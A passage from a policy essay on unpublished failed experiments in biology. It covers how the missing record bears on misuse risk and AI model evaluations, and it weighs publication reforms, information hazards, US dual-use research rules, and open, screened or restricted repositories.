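These scores weaken the argument that the missing record hinders misuse. If the answers are unpublished, the models must be working them out from general knowledge, and could do the same for other unpublished failures. Otherwise, the published record is more complete than the test's writers thought.

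But the test can include only failures whose causes experts already know, so it can't show how a model would handle a failure recorded only in one laboratory's notebook. It also measures diagnosis after an experiment has failed, when the money and materials are already spent. A record of failures is most useful before the experiment, when it can stop someone from trying an approach that won't work. A model that is good at diagnosis can prevent the second and third failed attempts, but not necessarily the first.

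#### What agents do with private records

*LabBench* (2026), a test built from unpublished records, comes closer to the question. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon collected 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The test is unrelated to *LABBench2*, the benchmark described earlier. For each decision, an agent sees the records that existed at the time and has to choose the next step without seeing what the laboratory decided. Graders then compare its answer with 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's decision.

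GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers gave them a one-sentence hint, the answers showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed.

This suggests that obtaining the record would not be enough. These agents had a laboratory's private results and still usually failed to see which detail should decide the next step. A short remark from someone who recognized that detail could help more than a large archive. However, the test is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. It also treats the laboratory's own decision as correct, when another choice might have worked as well.

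### What developers say about their newest models

AI companies test models for dangerous biological abilities before releasing them, and since 2025 they have reached more serious conclusions. When OpenAI released an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that they were necessary.

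In a post on the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic wrote that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

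Anthropic had teams of experts use version 5.2 of its model, released in November, to work on difficult projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Most participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, but no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered most.

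The agents in *LabBench* had trouble telling which details matter, even with a full set of records. A reader who had seen only successes might well have the same trouble, because details often look important only after an experiment without them has failed. Since the weakness seems about as likely with the failures as without them, it is hardly evidence that missing failures cause it.

The phrase "could not find anywhere else" is also hard to interpret. The model may be working out things that nobody published, or combining published facts that a person could never collect. Only the first would directly show that AI can replace the missing record.

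The effect also depends on which models a misuser can access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version open to everyone has strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply for the version with fewer restrictions. Participants in the novice trial faced no such safeguards. If safeguards work, a misuser may have to rely on weaker models or on trial and error, and the missing record would then hinder them more than the best models' scores suggest.

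MCNAIR, which published a review of the September decision, encourages Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with people, and commission independent risk assessments. None of the assessments described here measures how much a record of failures would add to what a model already provides.

Researchers could measure this with a harmless project instead of assuming it. They might ask beginners and experienced biologists to crystallise an ordinary enzyme, give everyone the same AI system, and give a random half of each group a list of the conditions that other laboratories had tried without success. The four groups would match the four cells of the earlier table. If the list saved little time, the missing record would be a weak barrier for people who have AI. If it saved beginners much more time than experts, the two kinds of ignorance would compound each other,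 as in the example. Results for one enzyme might not carry over to other work.

### How missing failures mislead defenders

People who assess the risk of misuse read the same literature as everyone else. If it leaves out most failures, they may underestimate how hard a project is. Ouagrham-Gormley believes that assessments have exaggerated the threat in this way for decades, and that this has led to expensive programmes that did little good.

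Some forecasters overestimated how well participants in the novice trial would do. Before the results were known, subject experts and people with a strong record in forecasting predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The first figure was nearly twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate. Unpublished failures may have contributed to this error, although Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. The forecasters were not too optimistic about everything, since participants did far better than expected on one routine task.

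Tests of AI models can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw data from routine laboratory work. It explains that everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss. An assessor who relied on those tests could overestimate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

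Assessors can also err by trusting the barrier too much. A company that believes unpublished failures will stop a beginner may release a model with weaker safeguards. In the novice trial, bad advice from the AI was part of the obstacle, but anyone who saw only the number of people who completed the task could easily have concluded that lack of skill would protect the public whatever the AI advised.

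The record of attempted misuse is also incomplete, because people who fail in secret don't publish. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the barriers to attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. Attacks are rare, which could be because few people want to carry one out or because many have tried and failed.

An estimate of risk depends heavily on how many attempts have failed. If ten groups have attempted a project and all have failed, their results are still compatible with a success rate as high as 26 per cent, because ten independent attempts at that rate would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. After 100 failures, the corresponding limit is 3 per cent. An assessor who doesn't know the number of attempts can't choose between these figures. Neither figure applies directly to people with AI systems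 that the earlier groups lacked.

Unpublished failures also make it harder to protect people. A government choosing which drugs to stockpile against an outbreak would rely partly on published animal experiments. If these overstate the benefits, as the stroke experiments probably did, the government could buy a drug that doesn't work, and researchers looking for a better one would repeat each other's failed experiments.

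## Should failures be published if they could also help misuse?

Few failures in biology would help an attacker. It is uncertain how much the absence of those few from the literature hinders misuse, but ordinary research clearly suffers when negative results go unpublished. A policy on publishing failures has to cover both the few that could help an attacker and the harmless majority, which most arguments for openness concern.

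### What publication would save

Publishing failures most obviously saves laboratories from duplicating work. Cure's *Science Has a Problem With Unreported Findings, and NIH Is Testing Fixes* (2026) points out that a laboratory that doesn't know about an earlier negative result may spend grant money and enrol patients only to get the same result again.

Mistaken claims also last longer when nobody publishes the evidence against them. Fessenden gives the example of a 2013 paper, which reported that a protein linked to Parkinson's disease helps cells clear away mitochondria, the structures that supply their energy. Another group looked for this effect in the same kinds of cells and found nothing, but its paper did not appear until 2023. Fessenden adds that an editor might have rejected it for showing only what the protein does not do.

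Publishing failures would also make estimates of effects more accurate. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all the trials had been positive, 67 per cent of the published ones would have been positive.

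In animal research, inflated effects lead laboratories to plan experiments that are too small. Ellis reports that the median effect in the cancer replication project was 85 per cent smaller than the median in the original papers. Unpublished failures are only one possible reason for this. But the number of animals an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if a drug's true effect is 85 per cent smaller than the published one, a laboratory needs

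1 / 0.15² ≈ 44

times as many animals. Eight mice in each group would become about 356. A laboratory that knew this would probably drop the idea, so most of the saving in animals would come from experiments that nobody runs.

Publishing failures would also benefit AI systems, because agents could find more of them and models could learn more realistic base rates. The gains measured so far are modest and come from chemistry.

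Wiley argues in *No to Negative Data* that, except in drug studies, most findings that disprove a hypothesis don't deserve publication, and that journals devoted to them needn't exist. This objection is strongest for full papers, which take months to write and review, and weaker for a line in a shared data file, which might take a few minutes to add and could still save another laboratory a week.

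### Registered Reports

The Registered Report is the reform with the best evidence behind it. *Who needs registered reports?* describes the format at *BMC Biology*. Researchers submit their question, methods and statistical tests before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle, whatever the result. The question still has to interest a broad readership, so not every null result can be published this way.

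In the psychology comparison described earlier, 96 per cent of ordinary papers reported positive results, but only 44 per cent of Registered Reports did. Suppose that both groups of researchers were testing equally good hypotheses, and that selective publication explains the whole difference. Positive results would then have to be

(0.96 / 0.04) / (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 31

times as likely as negative ones to reach print. The figure is plausible, because it is close to the ratio that Andrews and Kasy estimated by a completely different method. *Implementing open science* cites another count, in which 60 per cent of Registered Reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 11.

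Both ratios could be too high. Researchers choose whether to use the format, and they may prefer it for replications or for hypotheses they already doubt. If 70 per cent of the ordinary psychology studies had positive results to begin with, the first ratio would fall from 31 to about 10. P-hacking could also explain part of the difference, because researchers who have committed to an analysis have less room to try others.

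No comparable figures seem to exist for biology alone. The cancer replication project comes closest, since the journal *eLife* reviewed its plans in advance. Ellis reports that of 136 effects that were positive in the original papers, 43 per cent were significant in the same direction when repeated, 49 per cent were null and 7 per cent were significant in the opposite direction. All of these results were published, including many that an ordinary journal might have rejected. But they were all replications, so they don't show how often new biological hypotheses would fail under the same rules.

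Errington and colleagues report that more than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, mostly in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences. It suits experiments that test a specific hypothesis. A laboratory that tries 1,536 solutions to find one that gives crystals has no single prediction to register, so its discarded conditions would remain unpublished. Approval also doesn't guarantee a result, since the cancer project never finished many of the experiments whose plans had passed review.

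### Registries and funders

Registration could cover more experiments than Registered Reports do, because researchers only have to record a study before they begin. In 2018 the Dutch parliament passed a motion that registration should become the norm for animal studies. So far there is evidence about what researchers think of registries, but little about whether registries lead them to publish more failures.

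In the survey by Wieschowski and colleagues, 68 per cent of animal researchers agreed that registries would help avoid unnecessary repetition, and 84 per cent that they would add to paperwork. Registering a study takes an estimated 15 to 60 minutes if a protocol already exists, according to the questionnaire. On average, respondents rated the overall effect on efficiency between "no impact" and "somewhat increase". More than half disagreed that registering a study with a negative result would damage a researcher's reputation.

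They disagreed about when entries should become public. The largest group wanted entries released only with the lead researcher's consent, and the next largest wanted them released immediately. Requiring consent would protect ideas from rivals, but it would also let a researcher hide a failed study forever. A fixed delay of a few years would prevent this and still leave researchers time to publish.

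In their consensus statement, Curry and colleagues rely more on funders. They want grant applicants to report every outcome of their earlier grants, including null results and planned work they never started. They suggest that funders try out a one-page summary of null results for reviewers of the next application to read. Universities could hold "null-data clinics", where researchers present failures and what they learned about the method. These are proposals, and the statement describes earlier efforts as fragmentary and largely unsuccessful.

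The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to make publication mandatory. A mandate would help most where several laboratories run the same experiment and only those with positive results write it up, because readers could then see how much the result depends on local conditions. Many sponsors post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov late or never, which suggests that a legal duty needs enforcement. EUI Library's *Evaluating negative and null results* describes a gentler European idea, in which those who assess researchers give credit for skill, collaboration and open data even when the findings are inconclusive.

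#### What the US government has done

In *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), NIH adopted nine principles from a presidential order, including accepting negative results as positive outcomes. The plan's most concrete measure has been in place since the 2023 financial year: NIH expects the researchers it funds to share their data in established repositories whether or not they publish a paper. This could bring out far more failures than any journal, but readers may not be able to tell from unexplained raw data that anything failed. NIH also promises new initiatives against publication bias and yearly progress reports.

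NIH then began a replication initiative, which it describes as a way to reward such work and make it routine (NIH, 2026). The agency is also paying contract research firms to repeat selected studies. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, has proposed a journal for replications and null results. Another NIH project, LitCoin, would turn findings into records that computers can search. According to Cure, authors would submit a short abstract through a journal, software would extract the claims, and these would enter a shared database once the journal accepted the paper. The database would therefore still omit failures that no journal accepts.

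A new repository for failures may also attract few submissions. The team behind protocols.io, a site for sharing laboratory methods, reported in Science Editor (2018) that it had worked closely with researchers to encourage them to post negative results. Researchers readily shared positive results and discussion, but negative results were even harder to obtain than the team had expected. This is a reason to prefer measures that affect a researcher's next grant. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* notes that negative results may bring less prestige than new discoveries even when they are published.

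### Records built for AI

Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems could read directly. Each record would contain the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, a link to any preregistration, and the source of the data. This format would suit the large seaweed experiment well. For the discarded crystallisation drops, the most useful additions would be the number of attempts, the result of any positive control, and the suspected cause of failure. Without these, an agent could easily mistake a technical failure for a null result.

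Chauhan also wants journals and conferences to require a "training corpus card" with any paper produced by or with an AI system. The card would list the system's sources, how it handles retracted papers, and whether its own output can return to its database as if it were independent evidence. It would also state the "null-result coverage", the share of all recorded claims that are negative. This is 8 per cent on Chauhan's sample card.

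That figure could mislead. In the earlier example of 100 additives, 8 of the 24 published results were failures, so a database of those results would have 33 per cent coverage even though it lacked 72 of the 80 failures. A better card would compare the number of recorded failures with the number of attempts, where a registry or equipment log makes that possible.

A third proposal is a score for how well an AI system handles retracted papers:

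1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, would score 0.95. If there are none, the formula divides by 1 instead of 0, so a system that cites nothing gets a perfect score. Chauhan admits that most systems would score about 0.998 on ordinary questions because retractions are rare, and that the score is informative mainly for disputed subjects. Nobody has yet tested whether any of the three proposals makes an AI system's conclusions more accurate.

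### Information hazards

The argument for caution rests on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that true information will cause harm, or help somebody to cause it, once it spreads. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies it to biology. The paper suggests judging information by how much it adds to what is already widely available. If a harmful project requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Information is also more hazardous if it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or time.

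A list of dead ends can help misuse because it saves readers from repeating failed tests, whatever their purpose. In the earlier yeast enzyme example, knowing 20 dead ends saved the insider ten tests out of 17.5.

A reviewer who judged those 20 entries one at a time would see little reason to withhold any of them, because each saves only half a test, but together they remove more than half of the work. Leaving the entries scattered across many files offers less protection than it used to, because a deep research agent can collect them.

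The hazard also depends on who might use the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, sharing what is easy to discover does little harm, since they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, some may never make even an easy discovery on their own. Publishing a common failure that every competent laboratory meets and soon overcomes could therefore be harmless in the first case and hazardous in the second.

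It is difficult to predict which records could help misuse, because a harmless one can become hazardous when a technique gets cheaper, and by then nobody can withdraw it. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. But they also point out that much of biology is to some degree "dual use", meaning it could serve good or harmful purposes, and that no clear line separates the two. A rule of withholding anything doubtful would keep back a great deal of useful work if it applied to all of biology. It makes more sense within a small class of results that reviewers have defined beforehand.

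### How existing rules treat a failure

US rules on dual-use research define a class of work that could help misuse, though they were not written with negative results in mind. A 2024 policy covered research that could be expected to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm, according to the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. A negative result provides knowledge of what fails, so it could presumably qualify.

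The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it in July. It bans federal funding for work that would make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society. The definition of such work includes research that "seeks" a listed outcome as well as research that achieves one. An unsuccessful attempt therefore seems to fall under the policy, although its sections on scope and responsibilities don't mention negative or null results. Work that might lead to a listed outcome can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it.

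These controls apply mainly before the experiment, when nobody knows whether it will succeed. Lewis and colleagues recommend this timing, partly because publicly arguing over whether to release a finished result draws attention to it. The rules on publication are looser. Authors have to describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Research institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

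ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. It also lists "safeguarding knowledge" from high-risk experiments among the policy's aims. A scientist with a negative result in this area may struggle to tell which statement applies, especially if NIH also expects the data to go into a repository. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the policy's vague wording. Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance.

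Vague rules could lead researchers to leave more negative results unpublished. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years, but faces no such penalty for leaving a null result unpublished. When it is unclear whether the rules cover an experiment, not publishing is therefore safer for the researcher, even if the result is harmless. The guidance could reduce this problem by stating how the rules apply to failed experiments and who decides in doubtful cases.

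The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. It would therefore usually allow researchers to build a database of failures or train a model on one.

### Three possible policies

Governments and funders could make all failures open by default, screen a narrow class before release, or put failures in repositories that only approved people can use. They could combine the last two through tiered access, where most records are open, some require users to identify themselves, and a few require an approved project. Biologists already control access to some human genetic data to protect privacy. A negative result's tier should depend on what a reader could do with it, since a failure may reveal as much as a success.

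| Policy | Who gains | Who loses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open by default | Researchers everywhere, including those with few contacts; developers of AI tools | The public, if a collection of failures shortens a harmful project | Laboratories don't contribute, or a hazardous record gets out and nobody can recall it |
| Open, with screening of a narrow class | Nearly all researchers | Researchers in the screened class, who face delays and extra work | Reviewers miss hazards outside the class, or overlook what several entries reveal together |
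| Restricted repositories | Approved researchers, and companies that want to limit who sees their data | Small laboratories, students and outsiders who can't get approval | Someone steals or leaks the collection, or too few people use it to notice its errors |

Reviewers should screen only a narrow class of results. Suppose biologists submit 100,000 negative results a year, of which 20 are hazardous, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the hazardous results they screen but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the others. If they screen everything, they will hold back about 2,016 results, only 16 of them hazardous. If they screen only a class of 500 results that contains 15 of the 20, they will hold back about 22, of which 12 are hazardous. Eight hazardous results will then be published instead of four, but so will nearly 2,000 more harmless ones.

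That exchange is clearly good if the worst one result could do is waste a few months. If a single record could contribute to a catastrophe, four more releases might be too many, and the class should be wider. For most of biology, where a catastrophe isn't plausible, open publication with a narrow screen looks better than either alternative.

Leaving the decision to each laboratory would weaken any screen. Suppose ten laboratories have independently run into the same hazardous dead end, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them will publish is

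1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone. A shared review body would avoid this, but its mistakes would also apply to everyone.

Apart from limiting misuse, restricted repositories could attract ordinary failures that would never appear in an open one. A company that publishes a failure may lose its trade secret, but it might keep the secret if it shares the record only with people who have agreed to confidentiality. However, public AI tools could not use these records, and small laboratories might be unable to get access.

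#### What secrecy hides from defenders

Vaccine and safety researchers also need to know what has failed. Lewis and colleagues warn that withholding information makes it harder for well-meaning people to respond to a threat, and more likely that some of them will cause harm by accident. If few people can see a finding, few can check it, and a mistaken result may direct money towards the wrong defence.

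In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a similar problem with laboratory safety. If one laboratory finds that its precautions don't contain an organism and tells nobody, others may keep relying on the same precautions. Secrecy also makes it harder for regulators and colleagues to notice work that should stop. Reports that a safety measure failed should therefore usually be public, with any sensitive detail about the experiment removed.

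This reply is a strong argument against blanket secrecy but a weaker one against restricted access, because a restricted repository can still admit vaccine developers. Crawford and colleagues note that telling one key researcher can sometimes achieve almost all the benefit of publication with little of the risk. But it is hard to know whom to tell, because the person who could use a failure may be a student in another field or may not have started work on the problem yet. Approval would also have to be quick, because a six-month wait during an epidemic would amount to a refusal for a vaccine team.

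A public index of restricted records would help people who may need them find out what exists. Even a bare entry for an ordinary experiment would help readers interpret the lack of a published paper. But an attacker could learn from entries marked "restricted" which approaches experts consider dangerous when the work is most sensitive. The index might therefore list only broad subjects and a contact person, who could check what an enquirer needs before confirming that a particular experiment took place.
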